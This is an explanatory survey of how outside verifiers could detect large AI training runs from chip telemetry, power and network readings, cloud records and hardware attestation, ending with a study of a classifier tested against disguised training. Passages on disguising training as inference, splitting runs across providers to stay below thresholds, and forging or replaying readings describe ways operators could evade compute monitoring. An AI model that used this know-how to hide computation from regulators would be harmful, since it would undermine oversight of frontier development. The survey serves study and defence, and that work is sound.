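# Real-time monitoring of AI training runs on advanced chips: feasibility, privacy costs and predictive models of activity

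## What a training run looks like from outside

Real-time monitoring of AI training means observing computer chips as they run, to tell whether they are training an AI model and on what scale. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights from data, and it may pause and resume. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that determine what the model produces. Inference means using a finished model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. Companies do both on the same kind of hardware, specialised chips housed in data centres and connected by fast links so that thousands can work on one job. The US firm Nvidia designs many of these chips.

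Several proposals for governing AI would put duties on whoever trains the largest models. These duties are hard to enforce if nobody outside the company knows that a large run is under way, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments often have to rely on what AI companies report about themselves. Monitoring would add a verifier, an outside party such as a regulator, an inspector or a treaty body that checks what the chips are doing. The verifier would inspect the operator, which is whoever runs the chips, whether a cloud company, a data centre owner or an AI developer. Most proposals assume that the verifier cannot read the operator's code, data or model, so it has to work from the physical and commercial traces that computation leaves.

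### One training step

Training a language model consists of one step repeated hundreds of thousands of times. Each step uses a batch of tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. According to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook from the AI company Hugging Face, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, or about 230,000 steps.

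In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers and compute a prediction for each token. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and work out how a small change in each weight would alter the error in those predictions. The results are called gradients. Each chip has usually handled only its own share of the batch, so the chips must exchange gradients over the network and average them, which is called an all-reduce. They then update the weights and start the next step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the chips as working in lockstep, since none can start the next step until all have finished the exchange. The chips also periodically save the state of the model to storage, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run's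 progress.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains why by counting the operations in matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all of the work. Passing N tokens through a layer with a P-by-M weight matrix takes about 2NPM operations. The backward pass takes about 4NPM because it needs two multiplications of that size, one for the gradients of the layer's weights and one for the gradients of its inputs, which the preceding layer's gradients depend on. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, compared with two for inference. These figures are approximate because very long texts add work, and many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass.

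This factor of three is of limited use to an outside observer, because it holds per token and the observer rarely knows how many tokens were processed. A chip running inference at full capacity may perform as many operations per second as one that is training. But the ratio does fix how much computation someone hiding a training run still has to perform. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the energy this computation takes as a physical constraint on every form of disguise.

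Lockstep leaves a more distinctive trace, a rhythm in the power draw. A chip runs close to its maximum power during the computing phases and can drop almost to idle during the exchange. Choukse and colleagues report that these drops come from under a second to tens of seconds apart, depending on the job, and that power can swing by tens of megawatts at a single data centre. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. When one job runs across several sites, their power draw rises and falls in sync, as *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains.

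However, operators have their own reasons to remove this rhythm, because power swings at the wrong frequency can damage generators and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Alongside the training job, each chip runs filler arithmetic that can draw nearly 800 watts and slows down when training needs the chip. This removed the pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. A flat power curve is therefore no evidence that training is absent or being concealed.

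### How inference differs

Inference has two phases. The chips first process the user's whole prompt at once, which is heavy arithmetic much like the forward pass in training. They then generate the answer one token at a time, reading the model's weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually limits this phase. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the example of Google's TPU v5e chip, which must serve about 240 requests at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

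Training and inference also differ in memory use. In the same chapter's example, a model with 13 billion weights needs 26 gigabytes for the weights during inference, plus up to 6.7 gigabytes of cached data for each conversation of 8,192 tokens. Training it takes about 40 gigabytes for the weights, about 100 gigabytes for the values the update rule stores, and about 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results, spread over many chips.

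Inference also lacks a steady rhythm, because requests arrive when users send them and the serving software reshuffles its batch at every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore models inference as power fluctuation without any characteristic frequency, in contrast to a training cycle of about one second. This assumption is based on how serving software works, not on measurements the paper made at a real facility.

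Training is easiest to tell apart from inference during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers of reasoning models add a later stage in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the weights are updated based on the grades. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts this text generation among the costs of training. Such a run consists of inference for long stretches, so a verifier looking only for the pre-training pattern could miss it.

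### Where activity can be observed

Someone could take readings at several points between the chip and the power station. The readings would differ in how detailed they are and, more importantly for a verifier, in who could tamper with them.

| Observation point | What it shows | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's account | Identity, payment, number and type of chips rented, hours of use | The cloud company keeps the records; the customer supplies the identity details |
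| Chip counters | Power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory use | The operator |
| Network links | Which chips exchange data, how much and when | The operator |
| Power cable to a chip or server | Rapid changes in current | The operator owns the cable; a verifier can own the sensor |
| Facility meter | Total power of a rack, hall or building | The operator or the utility; a verifier can add its own meter |
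| Grid substation | Total power of a site, and rhythms common to several sites | The grid company |

The chip counters supply telemetry, readings that a chip or server reports about itself. Nvidia's standard software interface for these readings is NVML. Rahman and Tajdari use nine NVML readings, sampled once a second, and none of them contains code or data.

Network traffic is informative because training needs so much of it. The Meta site has one network for general connections and a separate, faster one that links the chips to each other at 800 gigabits per second per chip. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to show regular traffic between machines and comparatively little to or from the internet.

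Power is easy to measure, but harder to measure accurately and in enough detail. At Meta's site, grid power passes through main switchboards of around 3 megawatts each, then through smaller panels that feed the racks. Ardestani and colleagues found that the racks' own power supplies consistently overstate consumption, so the team corrects those readings against sensors in the panels. Their control system records power once a second, which is enough to calculate total energy use. It is too slow to show a training cycle that lasts one second, because that requires at least two readings per cycle.

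Kimpson and colleagues distinguish monitoring methods mainly by whether the verifier has to trust the operator. Chip logs, network taps and interviews with staff all rely on the operator's hardware or people, whereas a sensor the verifier clamps to a cable does not. This distinction seems right, but the verifier would still have to make sure that no power reaches the chips by another route and that batteries behind the meter are not evening out the load.

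### Tenants and operators

The risk of tampering depends on who might be hiding something. A cloud tenant rents chips and controls only the software that runs on them. The cloud company controls the layers underneath, including the hardware and the hypervisor (the program that divides a machine among customers), and can read the counters from there. A dishonest tenant can change its work to resemble something else or divide it among several providers, but it cannot rewrite the readings. Billing data is especially robust. Heim and colleagues judge it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the record of which machines it used and for how long.

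An operator who controls the whole machine can do everything a tenant can, and can also switch off the counters or send the verifier invented numbers. To rule this out, Rahman and Tajdari have to assume a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into the chip or its firmware that reports on or restricts how the chip is used. It would have to guarantee that the operator can't disable or alter the counters or send the verifier false readings. Rahman and Tajdari argue that methods of disguise carry over reasonably well between tenants and operators, because disguise takes the same energy for both. That may be true of disguising the work, but it doesn't protect against falsified readings.

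Most of the largest runs are harder to monitor from outside. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at, or in close partnership with, the biggest cloud companies, and Meta trains on its own site. When the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, no independent party controls the counters that record the training job's activity. Evidence that a cloud company can detect training by its tenants is therefore weak evidence that a regulator could detect training by the cloud company itself.

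### Four questions for a monitor

"Monitoring" covers four questions that need different evidence: where the chips are, who is using them, what kind of work they are doing, and how much of it.

Location matters mostly for export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could prove where they are. Providers use know-your-customer checks to find out who the customer is and who owns or controls it. Workload classification means using readings to decide what kind of work a chip is doing, such as training, inference or non-AI computing. Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how much computing is done, either from the number of chips and hours rented or, more precisely, from counters on the machines.

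A chip can be in its registered building, rented to a customer whose papers are in order, and still be training an undeclared model. If the type of work is unknown, accounting for a customer's total computing use gives only an upper limit on the size of any training run, because the total may have gone into one large run, fifty small ones, or running a chatbot. Knowing which chips are linked helps distinguish these cases, and O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypted connections between chips as a way to verify the links.

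Some of these questions can be answered months later from rental records and stored chip logs, such as who trained a model that has caused harm. Heim and colleagues distinguish such record keeping from active verification, and suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky activity, while riskier work may need continuous monitoring. The argument for monitoring in real time is that a finished run leaves a file of weights, and once someone has copied that file, inspecting the chips can't undo the copying.

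### Compute thresholds and the time to act

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty, such as reporting to a government, applies to a training run. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each in practice a single addition or multiplication. The best-known threshold, 10^26 FLOP, comes from US Executive Order 14110, which was issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025. Regulators like computation as a measure because new capabilities tend to appear first in models trained with a lot of it, and because outsiders can estimate it before the model is finished. But it is a rough proxy for danger, and better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

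How long a run takes to reach a threshold follows from an equation in EleutherAI's *transformer math*: total computation equals the number of chips, times the speed each actually achieves, times the duration. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real runs reach only part of the rated speed, a share known as utilisation, for which 40% is a reasonable assumption. For 100,000 chips:

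100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^19) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

By the rule of six operations per weight per token, this is enough to train a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. With DeepSeek's batch size, the chips would update the weights about once every nine seconds, slower than the one-second cycle in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues.

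A verifier has those 29 days to notice the run, rule out innocent explanations and act, and the run completes about 3.4% of the threshold each day. An inspector who came once a quarter could miss the whole run. The 29-day figure also depends on its assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would need around 90 days, which implies a rated speed of only about 630 trillion operations per second per chip; at 989 trillion, the same cluster would take 57 days. Ardestani and colleagues find that the GB200 does about twice as much work per watt as the H100, so a site with the same power supply could finish the 29-day run in roughly two weeks.

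A lower threshold leaves even less time. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, in How To Scale Your Model, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 17 days on some 19,000 Google chips. The 100,000 H100s would do the same work in under two days.

A developer could also stay below the limit at any one provider by training for two weeks with one cloud company and then moving the half-trained model to another, so Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of computation as well as the total. The executive order also set a rate threshold, requiring reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The cluster in the example peaks at 9.9 × 10^19 in 16-bit arithmetic, just below that threshold.

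## Design studies of monitoring systems

Researchers have published several designs for monitoring AI chips, most of which have not been built. The designs differ in what the system records, who sees the records and when, and what the verifier has to trust. The 2023 design that many later ones build on checks a training run after it happens. Later designs add readings that someone could watch while the chips run.

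### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring system that relies on the fact that a chip taking part in a training run has to hold some of the model's weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it, which changes with every training step. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) would freeze the chip, copy this piece to the operator's own storage and compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all. The hash can later prove which weights the chip held without revealing them. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that no other program can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before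 each snapshot.

The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run: the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the full weights from various points in the run. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspectors repeat only selected stretches and check that the results are close to the recorded ones. They do this on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. They learn whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run broke the rules, but they don't see the data or the weights.

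A sample is enough because a large run leaves snapshots on many chips. Suppose a share q of the operator's chips takes part in the run, each chip logs f snapshots a day on average, and inspectors count only snapshots from the past D days. A randomly chosen chip then holds a useful snapshot with probability q(1 − e^(−fD)). For a 90% chance of finding at least one, the number of chips to inspect over the length of the run is:

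n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fD)))

One of Shavit's examples is an operator with 100,000 H100s that uses about 4,000 of them for a year-long run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day window, inspectors would need to check about 60 chips over the year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy only about 300 chips, so inspectors would need to check about 770. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of that size anywhere in the world, among 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021.

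In these examples inspectors find the violation up to 30 days after the run has ended, when the operator already has the weights and may have copied them. The guarantee also covers only runs that reach twice the limit, since a snapshot from before the limit can't be used to prove a violation. Inspectors could act earlier by aiming at a fraction of the limit and sampling continuously, but they would need proportionally more inspections. By the formula above, catching the larger run at a tenth of its size would take about 600 inspections a year instead of 60. Sending the hashes to a server as the chips log them doesn't allow earlier detection, because inspectors can't learn anything about the run from a hash until the operator supplies the matching transcript.

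Forgery is an unsolved problem for this design. It relies on proof-of-learning, and researchers have found ways to fake the original version of that technique. Shavit's design needs a stronger version, because an operator who did the training knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than the run cost. One remedy is to make the operator log a hash of the settings and data before training starts. It is unclear how this would work for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns from its own graded answers, because that data doesn't exist in advance.

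Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those the operator puts forward. Much of the later work has been on closing this gap by classifying what the chips are doing.

### Cloud companies as observers

Heim and colleagues avoid the need for new hardware by assigning the monitoring to cloud companies, which already keep records to bill customers and fix faults. They interviewed six providers and reviewed privacy policies, and conclude that providers generally hold customer details, billing records, and readings of power and network traffic for whole clusters. Some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers design their services so that they don't normally see a customer's code, data or training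 settings.

A provider would first list the configurations it rents out that are large enough to train a frontier model, of which there may be only a few. It would record readings from known workloads on each one and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Any customer renting such a configuration would have to prove its identity and declare what it intends to run. Software would compare the readings from the customer's workload with the declaration, and staff would ask the customer to explain unclear cases. The provider would report violations and difficult cases to the regulator, which could also request summary figures. The detailed records would stay with the provider unless an investigation needed them.

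This comes much closer to real-time monitoring than Shavit's inspections do. The provider can also act on what it finds, by slowing a job or cutting off the customer. But the approach depends on the provider's honesty and the quality of its classifier. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also note that published classifiers were trained mostly on workloads the researchers ran themselves, with more uniform software and hardware than a commercial cloud has.

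### Training split across providers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls dividing a training run among several cloud companies at once "compute structuring", after the breaking up of bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. This used to be impractical because the chips in a training run have to exchange so much data. Newer training methods exchange data less often, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but developers who want to avoid detection may accept some loss of efficiency. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that frontier-scale data centres draw too much power and take up too much space to hide, so an evader would more plausibly use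 several smaller sites.

Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that providers can detect split training. Rahman and Tajdari say this depends on each provider reliably classifying the work on its own chips, and they conclude that the defence fails if tenants can disguise training as something else. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among five providers, so that each handles 2 × 10^25. If all five recognise the job as training and report it, a regulator who can link the accounts to one customer can add up the figures. If two mistake it for inference, the reported total is only 6 × 10^25 and the run appears to stay below the threshold.

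Network traffic offers another clue, because the separate parts of the run must exchange updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests watching how much data each group of chips sends and to which internet addresses. However, providers would have to share this information with each other, and developers could probably mask the traffic. The argument by Seferis and Fist therefore seems sound, but it depends on how accurate each provider's classifier is when a customer is trying to fool it.

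### Accounting for every chip-hour

Cloud companies are of little help if the suspected violator is a government that controls them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and assume the violator may spend billions of dollars on evasion. In their scheme, the operator keeps a register of everything its chips do. The verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and the operator passes if the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

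At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take up 8% of their time. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to account for at least 92% of all chip-hours, or more than 99% if the limit were 10^25 FLOP. Even when operators are honest, recomputing intermediate results leaves a gap between the computation they declare and what the chips perform. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could hide other work by claiming it was recomputation.

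Re-running declared work could provide part of the confirmation, as Shavit proposed. For live observation, Scher and Thiergart suggest what is in effect a signature check, which learns what declared work looks like and flags departures from it. An inspector reads the code to confirm that the chips are running an approved job, while recording their power draw and network activity. After that, the verifier watches only the readings, and the inspector returns to the code if the readings drift from the recorded pattern. This should be harder to fool than a general classifier, because the recordings come from the same chips and software that the verifier will be watching. Without such recordings, Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could make training look like inference by accepting a slowdown of about 20%.

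The drawback is that somebody has to see the code, and see it again after every major change. Inspectors may also struggle to confirm that the chips are running the code they were shown. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. In late 2024 they thought the method could be ready in under two years, but they didn't know how stable the patterns would be. Researchers have since tested the approach in the laboratory with external current sensors.

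Scher and Thiergart's other near-term proposal restricts the chips so that there is less to observe. The operator would divide its chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. The outside connection could carry the text that a chatbot receives and produces, but would be too slow for the gradients that chips exchange during training. Inspectors and cameras would check that nobody rewires the pods, and no one would need to read any code. They estimated that this could be ready within a year using existing equipment. However, the slow connections would also hamper permitted work that moves more data, such as generating video. Training methods that need less communication weaken the restriction, just as they make compute structuring easier.

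### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into four parts. The verifier has to establish that the declared work took place, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator will choose whichever part is easiest to get around, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. The paper describes six sources of evidence, or layers, each of which could in principle cover all four parts on its own.

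| Layer | What it records | What the verifier depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Functions built into the chip | Signed records of the code, data and models used | The chip's designer, manufacturer and security features |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Secure taps, and the keys to any encrypted traffic |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions | Secure sensors, and a trusted cluster for re-running declared work |
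| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | At least one informed person being willing to speak |
| Interviews | Staff's answers to questions agreed in advance | Inspectors noticing lies or contradictions |
| National intelligence | Information from human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | An agency whose findings other countries may be unable to check |

The taps and sensors would log data as the chips run, but the verifier would check it at intervals the parties would have to negotiate. The speed of detection would depend on how often these checks take place. Secured chips would do the analysis, and only a small amount of information would leave them, such as a verdict of compliant or non-compliant, which would protect the operator's secrets.

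On-chip functions give the most detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

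Separate devices avoid some of these problems because operators can add them to existing chips and device makers can design them purely for security. But they infer a chip's work from outside, so smaller violations could go undetected within their margin of error. High precision might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. The fastest links between chips are also hard to tap because they run through proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign.

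Governments could therefore collect evidence soonest from people. Developing a frontier model typically involves hundreds of staff, any of whom might disclose a violation. A government could reduce this risk by limiting the violation to a small, closely watched group, and automation may reduce the number of people it needs. Baker and colleagues expect that violators will be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. For now, the six layers provide much less redundancy than one would expect from six.

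### What makes a reading trustworthy

A dishonest operator can falsify a chip's own readings unless three conditions hold. First, the path from the sensor to the program that records the reading must resist tampering. Second, the chip must sign what it sends, so that the verifier can tell a genuine reading from an invented one. Third, the verifier must be able to confirm that the chip is running the approved monitoring software.

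O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could sign its readings. The chip creates a pair of linked keys and shares the public one before measurement begins. It keeps the private key in a security module and uses it to sign each reading. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the reading. However, the operator could save a week of signed readings from inference and resend them during training, unless each reading also includes a timestamp or a running count. The verifier also can't tell from the signatures whether the operator has handed over the readings from every chip.

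The signed readings can prove different things depending on what the chip measures. To account for computation, O'Gara and colleagues propose that the chip count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. Classifying workloads would need several readings, which could come from network switches as well as chips. Detailed workload verification would establish facts about the model or data, for example that the developer ran a required safety test or left a prohibited dataset out of training. It requires confidential computing, in which a program runs inside a protected part of the chip that even the chip's owner cannot read.

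Some of these features are already on the market. Ansari, who rates the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms, describes three on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia builds a secret key into the chip at manufacture. Secure boot lets the chip start only with firmware that carries a valid signature. The chip also supports attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity or the software it runs. Together these provide much of what signed transmission and verified software require, at least against ordinary customers. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against a capable government with physical access. Scale is also a problem, because the reports Ansari draws on describe confidential computing on only one H100 at a time, though Nvidia had suggested adding support for several linked chips in its next generation.

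The tamper-resistant read path is the least developed of the three. The H100 has counters for operations, memory use, network traffic and power, but they are meant for debugging and are read through firmware interfaces. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to measure computation, but also the weakest against a determined operator. One alternative is to spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance of computation runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other alternative is to put a separate processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering, and route all the chip's data through it. This is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip down.

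Ansari finds no working prototype of on-chip metering built for governance. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the world's chips have the feature, or five and a half to eight years in total. Shavit's training transcripts also need further research. Ansari rates cloud records, physical inspections and coarse power monitoring as ready to use, along with workload classification where customers cooperate. When Ansari's survey appeared in April 2026, no published study gave a false-positive rate (the share of permitted activity wrongly flagged) for power-based detection. Kimpson and colleagues filled part of this gap in October by testing detection at fixed false-alarm rates on simulated data centres.

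Researchers also lack reliably labelled readings from large, real training runs, since AI companies rarely publish them and academics rarely have enough chips. A 2026 proposal for a public telemetry observatory calls for publicly funded computing centres to publish their chips' readings, with a label for each job. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, on which the open model Apertus was trained. Privacy matters less there because Apertus's developers already publish its weights and training data. The observatory would begin with the counters that chips already have and could add power sensors, network taps and signed readings later.

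The main objection is that an operator can forge these counters or replay old readings, so publishing them would prove nothing about operators with a reason to lie. Participation would also be voluntary, and the centres that joined would mostly be ones that nobody suspects. A company might cite its participation as a reason to refuse stricter checks. The proposal allows for much of this, since its first aim is to give researchers data for building and comparing detectors. Even for that purpose, the centres would have to disguise some jobs deliberately, because cooperative operators don't disguise their ordinary jobs.

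## Experiments with the chip's own readings

Some researchers have tested how much a chip's counters reveal by running known workloads on small machines and checking whether a program can tell them apart. In an early example, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to help computing centres recognise jobs and match them to suitable hardware. They labelled 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster of Nvidia V100 chips, covering 26 variants of image, language and graph models, and recorded seven readings from each chip about nine times a second. Their best classifier identified the right variant 93% of the time from one minute of readings in the middle of a job, but only 82% of the time from the first minute, possibly because every job starts by loading and preparing data.

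All of these jobs were undisguised training runs, so the test can't show whether the readings separate training from inference. It did show that a few easily collected counters carry a lot of information, much of it in how the readings fluctuate. For one classifier, the variances of power draw and chip utilisation were among the three most useful inputs.

### Nine counters, once a second

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari used the same kind of readings to test whether a given chip is training a model, which is what a verifier would want to know. They also tried to hide the training. Their nine NVML counters cover how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Nvidia's chips have offered these counters for several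 generations, and reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the work. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), a study of wasted electricity, shows that this is also practical outside the laboratory, as it uses per-second readings from a large academic cluster that runs both training and inference.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight chips. They included 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised, for models ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 were non-AI work such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, along with idle chips for comparison. The runs total about 117 chip-hours, or five chip-minutes per run on average.

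### How the classifier decides

A simpler measure, the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it reads from memory, can't reliably identify training, although it is usually higher in training than in generating text. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell inside the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt gave almost the same result as training, as expected, because it is similar to the forward pass. A verifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

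The program cuts each recording into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 numbers, called features, from each window. Most are ordinary statistics, such as the mean, spread and maximum of the power draw. Fifteen features measure whether power, utilisation or memory use repeats after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Others measure the main period of the power draw, whether memory use is climbing, and how much of the time the chip is idle. Partway through the study, Rahman and Tajdari added the total energy used and the correlation between power and memory, which measures whether the two rise and fall together.

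One reading a second is too slow to show the individual training steps of many small models, so in those cases the classifier must be using slower patterns. The 100,000-chip run in the earlier example would take about nine seconds per step, which is slow enough for the counters to show each one.

The classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a label of "training" or "not training". The first question might be whether power varies by more than a tenth of its average, and the next whether memory use stays flat. A computer builds each tree from labelled examples by choosing, at each step, the question that best separates the two groups.

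A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its examples. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging the outputs of many trees, here 400, each built from a different random sample of the examples. Each question in a tree is chosen using only a small random selection of the features, about a dozen of the 166. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and averaging cancels out many of them. The average also estimates the probability that the chip is training. A regulator looking for secret training could act on a low probability and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company might wait for a higher one to avoid bothering its customers.

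For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari run two random forests in sequence. The first uses all the features to separate AI from other computing. The second separates training from inference and is not given absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. Otherwise it might learn to associate a particular wattage with training, which may not hold for another chip. They also tried simpler methods, including logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted values. It reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for the random forest, so much of the evidence lies in combinations of features.

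### Accuracy on new runs and new chips

Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, fitted the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. They kept all windows from one run in the same group, because windows from the same run are so alike that splitting them up would make the test too easy. The classifier labelled 98.2% of the 26,496 windows correctly and recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall). The false-positive rate was 3.06% per half-minute window, not per customer or per job, so false alarms would add up quickly on chips that are monitored constantly.

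The classifier was still 98.15% accurate with 5-second windows. Recognising a training run that lasts weeks would therefore take almost none of the time available, and the delay would come from checking the flag and deciding how to respond.

The classifier had an advantage in the test that produced the 98.2% figure, because its training examples could include other runs of the same program. Rahman and Tajdari therefore ran a separate test on undisguised work, in which they withheld every run of a given program from the training examples. Average accuracy was 97.6%, only slightly lower.

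They also tested the classifier on each of nine chip models after training it only on the other eight. It was 100% accurate on eight of the models and over 99% accurate on the B200. These results appear to cover only undisguised work, and the classifier had already been trained on many of the same programs running on other chips. The paper doesn't report a test that combines a new chip with an unfamiliar disguise.

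A classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the range of chips in its training examples. A classifier trained on just one model of data centre chip was still over 90% accurate on the other data centre models, but one trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data centre chips, which is no better than guessing. A regulator would therefore need readings from several kinds of data centre hardware, not just from a few desktop computers.

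### Disguised training

The rest of the study is a five-round contest between an evader and the classifier. In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training and then let the classifier learn from examples of them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise, some with several variants. In the last round, the evader could examine the inner workings of the previous round's classifier.

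The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier recognised. Each range runs from the most successful disguise to the least successful.

| Round | Classifier from before the round | After learning from the same disguises | After learning only from other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
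| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader has seen the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

New disguises often worked at first and stopped working once the classifier had been trained on examples of them. But a real verifier has examples only of disguises it has thought of or already caught, so the last column is the best guide to how well the classifier would detect an unexpected one. Even those results are somewhat optimistic, because the same two researchers invented all the disguises, and what the classifier learned from one may have helped it detect the next. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, raises the same objection to classifiers of this type and prefers a signature check, which needs no examples of prohibited work.

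The study's 98.2% figure is the classifier's accuracy over the whole collection, including inference, non-AI work and kinds of disguise it was trained on. For kinds it was not trained on, the average detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 families designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) wrongly gives 98.2% as the average for unfamiliar disguises, which makes the classifier look more robust than it was. The mistake is easy to make because the original paper's discussion at one point mentions the 98.2% together with the tests on unfamiliar disguises.

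The averages also overstate how well the classifier would do against an evader, because they weight every family equally, whereas an evader would choose whichever disguise works best. Among the 18 families designed without access to the classifier, the lowest detection rate was 59%. For the two designed with access, the rates were 43% and 87%. An evader can find the best disguise only by testing several against the classifier or a close copy of it, so a verifier would have good reason to keep its own version secret. Rahman and Tajdari have published theirs so that others can attack it, which is useful for research but means nobody should deploy that exact version.

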